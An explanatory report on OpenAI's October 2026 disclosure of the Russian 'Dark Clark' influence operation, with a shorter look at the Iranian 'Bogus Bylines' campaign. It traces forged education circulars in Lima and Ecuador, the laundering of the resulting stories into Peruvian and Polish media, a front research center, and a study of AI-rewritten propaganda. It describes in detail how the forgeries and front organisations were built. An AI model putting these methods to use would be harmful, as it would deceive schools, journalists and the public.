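# How Russia's Dark Clark operation impersonated officials and fabricated letters, audio and video

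## What OpenAI reported about Dark Clark

Dark Clark is OpenAI's name for a covert Russian campaign to influence public opinion and politics in Latin America. OpenAI disclosed the campaign on October 8, 2026, in its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, and said it had banned the ChatGPT accounts of the people running it. According to OpenAI, these people posed as education officials and got schools to hold events that could later be used as material against Ukraine. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and they got stories into real news outlets. They also ran a research center whose staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

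The same report describes a separate Iranian campaign, which OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines. Its members invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names, mainly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Both campaigns worked through a person or body that looked independent, the method that gives the report its title. OpenAI passed information on both to the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a blog article that quotes the report at some length.

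Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators of the Russian accounts wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from there, so they connected through VPNs, services that make a user's traffic seem to come from another country. They mainly used the chatbot to write internal reports on their own work for an unknown superior.

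Nobody has established who that superior was. OpenAI named no organization as responsible, although it pointed to possible links with Politology, also called La Compañía, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Some later coverage is less cautious. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news item of November 2026 based on reports from two other outlets, states as fact that Politology ran the campaign. The version to rely on is Antoniuk's, in which OpenAI reported only possible links.

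### Targets and aims

The operators targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries, according to Lautman's newsletter article on the report, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). OpenAI said much of the activity appeared intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of it appeared intended to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. This cautious wording is reasonable because OpenAI inferred the aims from the campaign's content without knowing who gave the orders.

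The clearest example of the anti-Ukrainian work comes from Peru, where the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains why they would choose him. Bandera led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War, and nationalists admire him for it. Others revile him, above all in Poland, because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian school that honors Bandera is therefore useful to anyone who wants to portray Ukraine as an exporter of extremism, and the same event can also be used to offend people in Poland. The stories could thus spread well beyond the listed countries, which are only where the operators worked.

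Other stories concerned domestic matters and did not involve Ukraine. According to BlackSeaNews, false instructions led some schools in Ecuador to stage an oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military company Blackwater. The operators claimed credit for a story that Argentina's President Javier Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Another example was a rumor in Bolivia that banks would limit cash withdrawals.

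OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the Milei story and the Bolivian rumor they claimed credit for may have been someone else's work. These claims are still evidence of the operation's aims, because even a false claim shows what the operators thought their superior wanted to hear. Apparently that included trouble in Argentine and Bolivian politics as well as news about Ukraine.

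### Four terms

An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), an August report on a different campaign, similarly defines covert influence operations as deception that conceals the identity or intentions of the people responsible. The emails to Peruvian schools are an example, since they were part of a Russian political project but used the name of a Peruvian government office. An accurate article can also be part of an influence operation if it serves a hidden sponsor, which is relevant here because a good share of what Dark Clark's employees published seems to have been honest work.

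A *persona* is an invented identity that operators use to deal with real people. The main one here was "Mia Clark," the name the operators used to hire researchers.

A *false front* is an organization or persona that looks independent and hides who controls it. The Russian example that OpenAI's report covers at greatest length is the Social Research Center, which Clark supposedly ran. It has its own section, titled "The 'research platform'."

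*Narrative laundering* means passing a planted story through a series of outlets until its origin is no longer visible. The operators used a false email to bring about an event at a school in Peru. The Peruvian press covered the event, then the Polish press did, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to it. A reader in Poland would have found nothing in the Polish report that led back to the email. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, used the term when speaking to NPR about the case and said Russians do such work constantly.

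### The Social Research Center and "Mia Clark"

The operation takes its name from Clark. The Social Research Center, or SRC, presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region's countries. Lautman writes that the operators used Clark's name to hire the center's researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the center, many of which contained original research.

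These people appear to have been deceived themselves. OpenAI concluded from "the available evidence" that they "conducted research tasks in good faith," in a passage that Antoniuk quotes, and that they did not know about the Russian connection. The company was right to hedge, because the banned accounts belonged to the employers and would seldom contain signs of what an employee may have privately suspected about a remote boss with an interest in India.

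The finding that Russians controlled the SRC starts from the operators' own internal reports. According to NPR, they claimed in these reports to run a fake think tank and to have recruited unwitting researchers. People who exaggerate to their superiors are unreliable sources, so OpenAI says that the operators "appear" to have controlled the center. Still, this claim is more credible than a boast about a rumor or some graffiti, because the articles are public and somebody commissioned them. It would also be harder to keep deceiving a superior about running an office, with salaries to pay and a publication schedule to keep, than about having started a rumor.

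It is unclear how 60-odd articles from a center devoted to India and Latin America served either of the campaign's aims. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes the center as the instrument of the whole campaign, a think tank used for covert activities against Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk distinguishes the center, a research body with mostly original output, from a campaign against Ukraine by the same operators. Antoniuk's account fits the details better, because the center's stated subject has nothing to do with Ukraine and its staff could hardly have worked in good faith on propaganda that they recognized as such. The operators may have been building a respectable name and a list of contacts for later use, which would be an ordinary reason to run a front. But this is a guess, and the articles would look the same if the operators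 had only wanted something solid to put in their reports.

OpenAI called the SRC "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" that it had disrupted in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny, citing the report, says the company exposed 30 covert influence operations in that time. OpenAI also placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of a six-category scale of reach, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The SRC's complexity lay mostly in managing people. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI attributes most of the center's original content to its co-opted staff, so ChatGPT did only a small part of the writing.

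On August 25, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned another cluster of accounts originating in Russia, whose users were promoting a second Russian front, the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Lautman notes that the institute published copied research and put the names of real researchers on articles they had not written. That kind of fraud is cheap but easy to expose, since any of the researchers can find the article and object to it. The SRC's operators paid real employees, so nobody could expose its articles by checking whether the authors had written them.

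### The 2020 precedent

According to NPR, OpenAI compared the SRC to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet and hired writers who did not know whom they were working for. NPR links the outlet to Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, which took part in efforts to influence the 2016 American election. The outlet targeted left-leaning American voters, and Facebook and Twitter removed the accounts behind it in September 2020.

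The two schemes work in basically the same way. Russians set up an organization with a plausible public purpose, recruit outsiders who believe in that purpose, and stay hidden while the outsiders produce fluent, locally informed work under their own good names. The 2020 operation used a news site, while the SRC used a research institute aimed at a different continent and a subject much further from any election.

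The likeness also points toward Prigozhin's old organizations, as do OpenAI's hints about Politology. But it is weak evidence of a connection, because the 2020 scheme had been public knowledge for years by the time Dark Clark came to light, and any group could have copied it. The comparison does support OpenAI's remark that both operations in its October report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," with AI making some of the work easier.

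### From the school emails to the report

The public part of the story runs over less than five months.

- **May 21, 2026.** Schools in Peru receive false instructions to hold events of 10 to 15 minutes in honor of three Ukrainian political figures. The exact day comes from BlackSeaNews, at third hand; Bot Mutiny, closer to OpenAI's text, has only the month.
- **July 2, 2026.** The Polish outlet *Myśl Polska* publishes an article to which NPR links as the Polish report on the school event. It follows the emails by six weeks.
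- **Around late July 2026.** Peru's education ministry issues a warning about the false instructions after a formal query from the Ukrainian embassy. BlackSeaNews puts this two months after the emails, which would mean that the story had already reached Poland before the ministry disowned the event.
- **August 25, 2026.** OpenAI reports on the International Burke Institute.
- **October 8, 2026.** OpenAI publishes its report on Dark Clark and announces the bans.

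Several kinds of evidence about Dark Clark are available, and they can prove different things. The activity on the banned accounts shows what the operators asked ChatGPT to do and what they told their superior. Only OpenAI holds these records, and it warns that the operators' claims of success "cannot be taken at face value." Anyone can check press reports. The Peruvian outlet *Extra*, for instance, reported that one such school event took place, which confirms the event but not who arranged it. Some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, which establish that those claims were false and that people had noticed them. In February 2026, the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners published leaked internal documents from Politology that describe the network OpenAI suspects of a connection. These documents alone cannot show that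 the same people used the ChatGPT accounts. Comparing Dark Clark with other operations, like the one of 2020, helps to judge how unusual it was and how far it got.

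## What the ChatGPT accounts show

The banned accounts let OpenAI read what the operators typed, most of it in Russian. Reporters in Lima or Warsaw could see only what reached the public. Lautman writes that the operators had ChatGPT translate and edit material, prepare reports for their superiors and help with campaigns about Ukraine and domestic politics. The reports were the main use. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign content with its models, and according to NPR, fake material made up a minority of the workload, though neither gives a percentage.

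OpenAI sees only work done with its own products. If an operator typed a forged letter in a word processor or used another company's model, these accounts would contain no trace of it. The small share of fakes in the accounts is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted from ChatGPT, but it is not a reliable guide to how many fakes they made overall.

Russian prompts and VPN connections do not prove that the operators were in Russia, since people in many countries write Russian and VPNs hide their users' locations. The Russian prompts do make it less likely that the Social Research Center's Latin American employees ran the accounts. Prompts can also reveal attempts to hide who the operators are. OpenAI reported in August that the operators in the Burke Institute case told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. OpenAI could see that instruction, but people who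 read the resulting comments on Substack or X saw only the edited English.

### Request, use and effect

A prompt proves that somebody asked ChatGPT for something. It takes other evidence to show that the person used the answer, and further evidence to show that the answer had any effect.

OpenAI has the users' requests in writing, so there is little doubt about what they asked for, but a request may not produce anything. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li." The models refused, so the prompt shows whom these people wanted to harass, but it gave them no insults to post.

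To show that ChatGPT's output was used, an investigator has to find it outside ChatGPT. OpenAI did this unusually well in the case of Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media outlet whose associated accounts it also banned. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that a single prompt in that case produced seven draft posts and that different X accounts later published six of them. Six matches out of seven are unlikely to be a coincidence, but OpenAI could not independently confirm how the material got from ChatGPT onto social media, according to The Record.

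The evidence that Dark Clark used its material is patchier. Antoniuk reports that some of the fake leaked documents and audio scripts circulated online. The operators may have abandoned the rest or sent it privately to people who never published it.

Proving that the operators used the generated material does not prove that it had an effect, which is harder to show. OpenAI found the Burke Institute's generated posts on five platforms, so the operators did use them, but typical posts got few views. The school events in Peru drew press coverage in two countries, but the accounts mainly contain the operators' own version of what they did. According to Lautman, the operators reported that some schools had followed the emailed instructions and sent back photographs, and that the operators had then placed articles about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. OpenAI confirmed that the articles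 appeared, but only the operators' own claim links them to the placement. A local paper might well have covered such an odd school event without any prompting from Russia.

### Reports to an unknown superior

Without the internal reports, much of this would have looked odd but unrelated. A parent in Lima could see a strange school ceremony, a reader in Poland could see an article about it, and a visitor to the center's website could see research on the Indian diaspora. According to NPR's summary of its story, the reports provided information about influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Peru's education ministry had by then disowned the instructions to schools, so the public could know they were false without knowing who had sent them.

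The reports also openly describe things that an operation would normally hide. An operator who has to conceal an impersonation from the school can still boast of it to a superior who ordered that kind of work, so the reports are fairly good evidence of methods.

The operators' reports are less reliable about results, because the people writing them presumably wanted to look effective, and their superior may have had few other sources on school events in Peru or rumors in Bolivia. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. BlackSeaNews goes further and says that they asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own. This detail is third-hand, and NPR, Antoniuk and Lautman do not mention it, so it should carry less weight than the finding of false credit. If it is accurate, the operators were doing something more deliberate than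 exaggerating their successes.

Besides the Milei and Bolivian bank stories, BlackSeaNews lists among these claims a fabricated story about the sale of a Brazilian influencer to Ukraine, and Lautman mentions graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Some of these may really be the operators' work.

It is harder to catch an operator taking credit for a real protest than inventing one. A search of the local press will probably turn up nothing about an invented protest, which makes the claim look doubtful. When somebody else organized a real protest, the operator's claim looks confirmed because the search finds an article with the right place and date.

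Better evidence that the account users were involved would be material they had before it became public, such as a draft of the school email written before the email arrived, or a photograph that no newspaper had printed. OpenAI has the prompts and can check their timing. However, NPR, Antoniuk, Lautman and Bot Mutiny do not date the prompts in their coverage of OpenAI's report, so their readers have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about which claims are credible.

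An operation's description of itself is sometimes accurate. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports on a group that had used OpenAI's models to write what looked like marketing materials, offering fake social media campaigns and "social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources." People selling a service have at least as much reason to exaggerate as people reporting to a boss, yet OpenAI found that the description was consistent with the group's online activity. Some claims in the Dark Clark reports failed the same kind of check.

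### What ChatGPT added to each tactic

ChatGPT's role is least certain in the emails to schools, which led to the operation's best-known success. Bot Mutiny and Lautman both describe the emails, but neither says that ChatGPT wrote them. It may have helped, since the operators used it for translation. But the trick depended on an address that seemed to belong to Lima's education authority and on schools' readiness to follow that authority's instructions. Anyone with good Spanish and some familiarity with official letters could have written the text.

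AI use is not in doubt for the forged documents, because OpenAI found that the operators created fake leaked documents with ChatGPT. People forged documents long before language models existed, so the tactic did not depend on one. But a model lets a Russian speaker produce passable Spanish in the style of a government memo at any hour, without a translator who might reveal the work.

OpenAI also documented scripts that ChatGPT wrote for audio recordings. Any competent writer could have written them, and they do not show how the operators produced the voices.

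The published accounts document the use of AI to pitch news outlets only on the Iranian side, where operators drafted emails to editors with ChatGPT. The Russians said they had got stories into the press, but how they approached the outlets is unclear. A pitch is short and easy to write by hand, and the difficult part is getting an editor to accept it. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, when the company first reported on several influence operations at once. According to KQED, he said that AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the main problem, which was distribution. Dark Clark's operators used schools and newspapers to distribute their material.

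AI use is best documented in the operators' reports to a superior, where it mattered least to the public. The operators could have written these reports themselves, but ChatGPT saved them time.

The documented uses fit OpenAI's view that the operation resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. BlackSeaNews attributes a stronger view to the company, that AI opened no fundamentally new lines of attack but considerably improved the naturalness of the language, the scale and the speed. AI plausibly improved the language, since the operators were working from Russian into Spanish. The claim about scale is harder to reconcile with the research center's articles, the operation's largest known body of writing, which came mostly from paid human researchers. Nimmo had described the operations of 2024 as "mixing the two," human work and AI. Dark Clark also mixed them, but with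 much more human work.

Darren Linvill told NPR that the operators had used AI to save effort, much as other people do, and that the "shortcut" had helped to get them caught. They had tried to stay hidden by using VPNs and a false name, and by employing people who did not know whom they worked for. But they also used ChatGPT to write reports on the operation for their superior, and OpenAI, an American company, looks for influence operations among its users. OpenAI would have had far less evidence if they had written those reports in an ordinary text editor.

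The Burke Institute case was similar. OpenAI began by investigating AI-generated social media posts, which led it to a website whose articles its models had not written. The company said that even a supporting use of AI can expose the wider operation. This works only if the operators use a service whose owner can inspect their accounts. People who run an open model on their own computers leave no such record with a provider, and other groups may have learned from Dark Clark to use one for tasks such as writing monthly reports.

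### A Russian site that relied on AI

Linvill had already co-written a study of a Russian operation that got much more out of AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*, examined DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence network. The site mixed planted stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, into a steady supply of ordinary news. One story falsely claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

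The site was useful to researchers because it changed its method abruptly. Until September 20, 2023, its operators copied articles word for word from other sites, mainly the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day, they used a language model to rewrite other outlets' stories. The switch was easy to date because the operators carelessly left a notice in an article published that day saying it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model." Other articles included leftover notes about the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone toward NATO. Some of these notes scored the importance of a source article, which suggests the model also helped choose what to rewrite.

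Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had posted and compared the periods before and after the switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline to avoid making the increase look larger. They cannot rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as more staff or money, which could also have raised output.

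The study also found a change in subject matter, which it measured using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an article that a statistical model assigns to topic i, out of 28 topics. An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, about one and a half times the earlier figure, though the paper calls this almost double. The average also describes only the mix of topics within each article, so a site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would still score zero. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened its coverage, because after the switch it could draw on mainstream outlets and translated Russian state media, and have the language model add the desired slant.

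In a second test, another language model scored how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. The war between Israel and Hamas, which began in October, could account for some of these changes, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

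To test whether the rewritten articles persuaded readers, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch, which had been copied from other outlets, and ten from after it. They asked how far readers agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods increased agreement, the older ones slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible either way (P = 0.513). Twenty articles on one subject are a small sample, so this does not prove that the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the copied ones.

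As fronts, DC Weekly and the Social Research Center both needed to publish ordinary material to be believable. DC Weekly's operators first copied articles and later used machine rewriting. The Burke Institute's operators mostly copied theirs: 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled came from elsewhere on the internet. Dark Clark's operators had access to a much better model than GPT-3 but still hired people, perhaps because they wanted things a model couldn't provide, such as interviews with local experts. They published far less as a result. DC Weekly averaged more than 90 articles a day over the months in the study, while OpenAI identified 60-odd from the center in total.

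## False official emails to schools, and the news stories made from them

Outsiders can check the Peruvian school events better than most of what the operators boasted about, because a copy of the forged order is public. On July 20, 2026, eleven weeks before OpenAI reported on Dark Clark, one of Lima's seven local education offices warned its schools about the forgery and attached a copy. The warning, UGEL 06's *Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR* (2026), also includes a July 17 memo from the office's superior, the Regional Directorate of Education of Metropolitan Lima (DRELM), which the operators claimed to have impersonated.

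The Lima officials did not name a culprit, and neither document mentions Russia. The link to the operators comes from OpenAI, which read their claim to have emailed schools in the directorate's name in May 2026. The month, the authority and the subject all match the forged order. But the operators also took credit for other people's work, and they could have learned of the forgery when DRELM exposed it in mid-July. An earlier article in the Lima newspaper La Razón, *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (June 26, 2026), credited the Ukrainian embassy with one of the events and did not mention an email. If the operators described the email to their superior before July 17, they very likely knew about it because they had sent it. Press coverage of OpenAI's report does not say when they described it.

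The evidence for the later steps is uneven.

| Step | Claimed by the operators | Confirmed by OpenAI | Visible to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email in DRELM's name orders schools to hold an event | Yes | Reported as the operators' claim | Yes, in the forged order that UGEL 06 attached |
| Schools hold the event | Yes, "some schools" | Found matching press stories | Yes, for at least one school |
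| Schools send photographs back | Yes | Reported as the operators' claim | No |
| Peruvian outlets publish stories | Yes, and they claim to have placed them | The stories, though not who placed them | Yes |
| Polish outlets publish stories | Yes, and they claim to have placed them | The stories, though not who placed them | Yes |
| A Polish member of the European Parliament reacts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

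### The forged circular

The order is a circular dated May 12, 2026, directing the heads of all public and private schools in Metropolitan Lima to hold an activity on May 21 for the National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity. Schools may have had more than a week to prepare or ask questions, because May 21 was the date of the event and not, as BlackSeaNews reports, the day they received the instructions. A school that looked up the date would have found a real occasion, the United Nations' World Day for Cultural Diversity for Dialogue and Development, although BlackSeaNews calls the day invented. The forgers used the last part of the UN day's name in the title of their annex.

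The forgers asked for little class time. They told teachers to print and display photographs of President Volodymyr Zelensky, Symon Petliura and Stepan Bandera, and to explain the men's contributions to Ukrainian culture and why modern Ukraine regards them as heroes. The circular uses language familiar to school administrators, about intercultural respect and solidarity between peoples, and cites Peru's general education law and national curriculum. It also cites "institutional coordination" with the Ukrainian embassy, which gave the school a reason for the unusual subject and later allowed newspapers to credit the embassy.

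The forgers told each school to send at least seven photographs, a video and a PDF report on its own letterhead by nine o'clock on the evening of the event. The report had to give the number of pupils, the grades, the time, and the name and post of the person responsible. The forgers also encouraged schools to post about the activity on their official social media pages. They said schools with good reports would compete for a US$15,000 grant, with three winners.

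Several details should have raised suspicion. Schools had to send the material to a Gmail address that began with words imitating the directorate's official domain. The Spanish text also used the English word "grant," which is the ordinary word in Russian but which a Lima official would probably have avoided. This is a weak clue, because many Latin Americans who deal with foreign donors use the word too.

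The file number was more convincing because it matched a real file in the education ministry's document system. But when DRELM looked it up, the file was for a private citizen's request for an electronic mailbox. The forgers may have copied the number from a genuine document or guessed one in the right range.

The forgers were less accurate about how the directorate distributes its circulars. The directorate sent a genuine circular about the start of the school year, dated March 5, to the heads of the seven local offices (DRELM, 2026). It sent its July warning to the same offices, and UGEL 06 then passed it on to its schools. The forgers wrote directly to the schools and listed the local offices only as recipients of a copy. They also numbered their circular "12-2026," while the genuine documents have five-digit numbers such as 00053-2026. A busy principal could easily have missed both mistakes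 in an order marked compulsory, though an experienced school secretary might have noticed either one.

### A real event as raw material

Only the operators have described schools sending back photographs. Their account is plausible because the circular told schools to send them, but the directorate's memo does not mention any school that complied, and it is unclear how many did. Extra and La Razón each reported an event at one school, possibly the same one. The forgers had addressed all of Metropolitan Lima, so the known response was very small.

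The operation needed only one school to comply, though. Teachers there would take real photographs of children under a portrait of Bandera in their own classroom, and the report would be on the school's letterhead. An expert might find signs of manipulation in a fabricated photograph, but these would have none. The school would also confirm the event to any journalist who called. The photographs would not show that the school had held the event because of a false official email.

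The invitation to post on social media served a similar purpose. A reporter who finds a school's own post has no particular reason to suspect that somebody planted it, and the operators would not need to contact the press.

### Bandera and Volhynia

Few Peruvians have strong feelings about Stepan Bandera, but his name comes up in Polish party politics, which is why an event in Lima could interest Polish editors.

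Bandera was born in 1909 in Galicia, then part of Austria-Hungary, and led the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists and later its OUN-B faction. Polskie Radio's *Ukraine's wartime identity, not nationalism, drives historical choices, analyst says* (2026) says he was responsible for a proclamation of Ukrainian independence. In 1943 and 1944 the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), which grew out of this movement, killed tens of thousands of Polish civilians in Volhynia and neighboring Eastern Galicia, now mostly in western Ukraine. Polish units killed a smaller number of Ukrainians in reprisal. Many Poles regard the massacres as genocide and see any honor for Bandera as an honor for the killers.

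Many Ukrainians associate the same movement mainly with resistance to Moscow. IPN's *Trwanie przy tradycji OUN-UPA ma i będzie miało opłakane skutki*, an article from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance whose title predicts "lamentable" effects from clinging to this tradition, still describes OUN and UPA as an independence myth that helps mobilize Ukrainians in the present war. People gathered at Bandera's monument in Lviv on January 1, 2026, for the 117th anniversary of his birth. The forgers drew on this existing admiration when they invented an embassy effort to promote him to Peruvian children.

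The choice of portraits in the circular fitted an older Russian theme. *Wielka dekomunizacja* (2017), a study by OSW, a Warsaw research center on Eastern Europe, described a Russian propaganda effort to equate Ukrainian patriotism with the radical nationalism of the Second World War, which Moscow calls "fascist." Petliura led Ukraine's short-lived republic after the First World War, and soldiers under his government carried out pogroms against Jews. Zelensky, the sitting president, is Jewish. Once a teacher has hung the three pictures side by side, a photographer can present them as one tradition.

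The timing also helped, whether by luck or by design, because Polish editors already had an audience for a story about Bandera when the one from Lima arrived. Polskie Radio reported on June 2 that Kyiv had recently honored figures from the independence movement, and quoted a Ukrainian analyst who attributed this to a wartime search for identity. Poles reacted angrily. In Radio Kraków's *Czy nie jest pan rozczarowany tym, że premier nie wyklucza odebrania odznaczenia*, an interview about whether Poland should take back a decoration from Zelensky, the guest agreed that a wave of outrage had passed through the country, including among people who supported Ukraine. The dispute continued into July, when Przemysław Czarnek, a candidate for prime minister, used a speech on the anniversary of the Volhynia massacres to criticize a decision Zelensky had made in May, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish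 right-wing PM hopeful renews attack on Ukraine over WWII massacres* (2026).

### A friendly article in La Razón

On June 26, La Razón announced in a headline that the Ukrainian embassy had brought a cultural and educational activity to a school in San Borja, a district of Lima. The story is credited to the newsroom. Its tone is warm throughout, and it ends with a section on the friendship between Peru and Ukraine. A reader who knew no Polish history would probably have come away thinking well of the embassy.

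The paper gave no source for its opening statement that the embassy had supported the event. It also didn't give the date of the event, which is strange in a news story. If the school followed the circular, the event took place five weeks before the story was published. The paper also gave no source for the next passages, about the three portraits and the teachers' explanations, which closely match the circular's instructions to teachers.

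La Razón cited sources only further down in the article, and they were social media posts. It quoted two users of X. One wrote that the embassy had promoted the activity, that the school had printed portraits of Ukrainian heroes, and that teachers had explained their outstanding contribution. The paper did not explain who this person was or how they knew. It introduced the other user as a Ukrainian citizen who had heard about the event from a friend at the school, so this account was secondhand at best. La Razón also cited posts by "the organizers" without identifying them, though a reader would naturally assume that they were the embassy or the school.

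According to the article, these organizers posted that the embassy had supplied teaching materials challenging the view that Ukrainian insurgents were responsible for the "Volhynia massacre." The forged circular does not mention Volhynia, and the title of its annex lists only pictures of the three men, so somebody added the subject between May 12 and June 26. It would have meant nothing to most parents in San Borja, but to a Polish reader it turned a tactless display of portraits into denial of a massacre. One would expect such an addition if somebody was preparing the story for use in Poland, but it could also have come from an enthusiastic supporter of Ukraine who posted about the event on their own initiative, or from a real teacher who added something to the lesson.

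La Razón did not quote the embassy, the school's principal, a teacher, a parent or an education official, and the article gives no sign that the paper tried to reach them. The only Ukrainian official whose remarks it reports is Zelensky, who was speaking about the war at a NATO meeting in Brussels and at a summit with Nordic and Baltic leaders. The paper also cited the news agency EFE on European Union aid to Kyiv. These parts are properly attributed but have nothing to do with the school, and they make the article look better sourced than it is.

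The file name of the picture at the top indicates that it passed through WhatsApp at 2:30 p.m. on June 25, the day before publication. The name probably reflects the newsroom's habits and does not identify the sender or show that the paper received a ready-made story, because La Razón also used WhatsApp for its own front page a few days later.

La Razón's article doesn't include a response from the embassy, but DRELM's memo of July 17 records that the embassy had expressly denied any connection with the activity, including coordinating it or sending documents about it. The false file number and the Gmail address support the denial, although an embassy embarrassed by such an event would have a motive to deny it. Neither the memo nor the article includes a response from the school.

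NPR, Bot Mutiny and Lautman do not mention La Razón's article in their coverage of OpenAI's report. The article matches the operators' account in subject, place, timing and use of the embassy's name, but this is not enough to conclude that the operators planted it.

### From Peru to Poland

Lautman writes that the operators spread propaganda through legitimate news outlets. This appears to be right in the sense that the operators didn't set up any of these outlets' websites themselves, but getting a story into one outlet can be far easier than getting it into another.

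La Razón, which ran the story on the school, is an established Lima newspaper. It has a print edition and covers ordinary Peruvian news. Its front page for November 22, 2022, names the paper's director and leads with an investigation into an accident at Lima's airport that killed two firefighters (La Razón, 2022).

NPR describes Extra only as a Peruvian outlet. Extra's article, which NPR links to, has a very different headline from La Razón's. It presents the event as a controversy at a Lima school that put historical figures at the center of debate. Anyone who wanted to use the Peruvian stories elsewhere could therefore choose between one about an embassy proudly teaching children about Bandera and one about a school in trouble for doing so.

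*Myśl Polska*, which published its article on July 2, is a Warsaw periodical on social and political affairs. NPR calls the article a news report, but its headline, which calls Zelensky a continuer of Bandera, suggests a commentary. The periodical had been interested in this subject for years. A library catalogue lists both men as subjects of *Nowi "bohaterowie" Ukrainy* ("Ukraine's new 'heroes'"), an article it published five years earlier (Piętka, 2021). An editor there would not have needed much persuading to take a story about portraits of the two men in a Peruvian classroom, so its publication in *Myśl Polska* is weaker evidence of the operators' skill than publication in a Polish national daily with no such history would be. The periodical's staff may also have found the story in the Peruvian press on their own.

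The three articles also describe the same event differently. *La Razón* called it a cultural exchange and *Extra* called it a local controversy, while the headline in *Myśl Polska* is about Zelensky's political ancestry. The school matters less in each successive article, and a reader in Warsaw who wanted to check the claim would have had to start with a school 11,000 kilometers away.

A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning the entry of people who profess support for Bandera. Accounts of OpenAI's report differ slightly on the sequence. According to NPR, the Polish report about the school event prompted the suggestion. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, some of the matching press stories already included the politician's reaction, which would mean the politician had responded to an earlier article or to a reporter's question. Either way, the reaction was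 public, and OpenAI confirmed it and based its rating of the operation's reach partly on it.

The suggested ban would mainly affect Ukrainians traveling to Poland, so a forged order to schools in Lima was now being used in an argument about Poland's own border. OpenAI wrote in its report that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" historical tensions between Poles and Ukrainians. There is stronger evidence that it fed on those tensions than that it added to them. The dispute over Bandera was already intense before July, and one politician's suggestion does not show that the Lima story made it worse.

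### The oath in Ecuador

The loyalty oath in Ecuador became public a month earlier, in mid-June, when videos spread on social media showing children repeating it after a teacher. The Ecuadorian flag and a photograph of President Noboa with Erik Prince of Blackwater were at the front of the room.

*¿Estudiantes deben jurar lealtad a Daniel Noboa en Ecuador?* (Chanatasig Solórzano, 2026) reported that Gilda Alcívar, Ecuador's minister of education, sport and culture, denied on the evening of June 16 that the ministry had issued, authorized or endorsed the instructions. School heads in Quito and Guayaquil had received them from a Gmail account that imitated the ministry's directorate for continuing training. The sender had attached posters and instructions for the oath and asked for photographs as proof.

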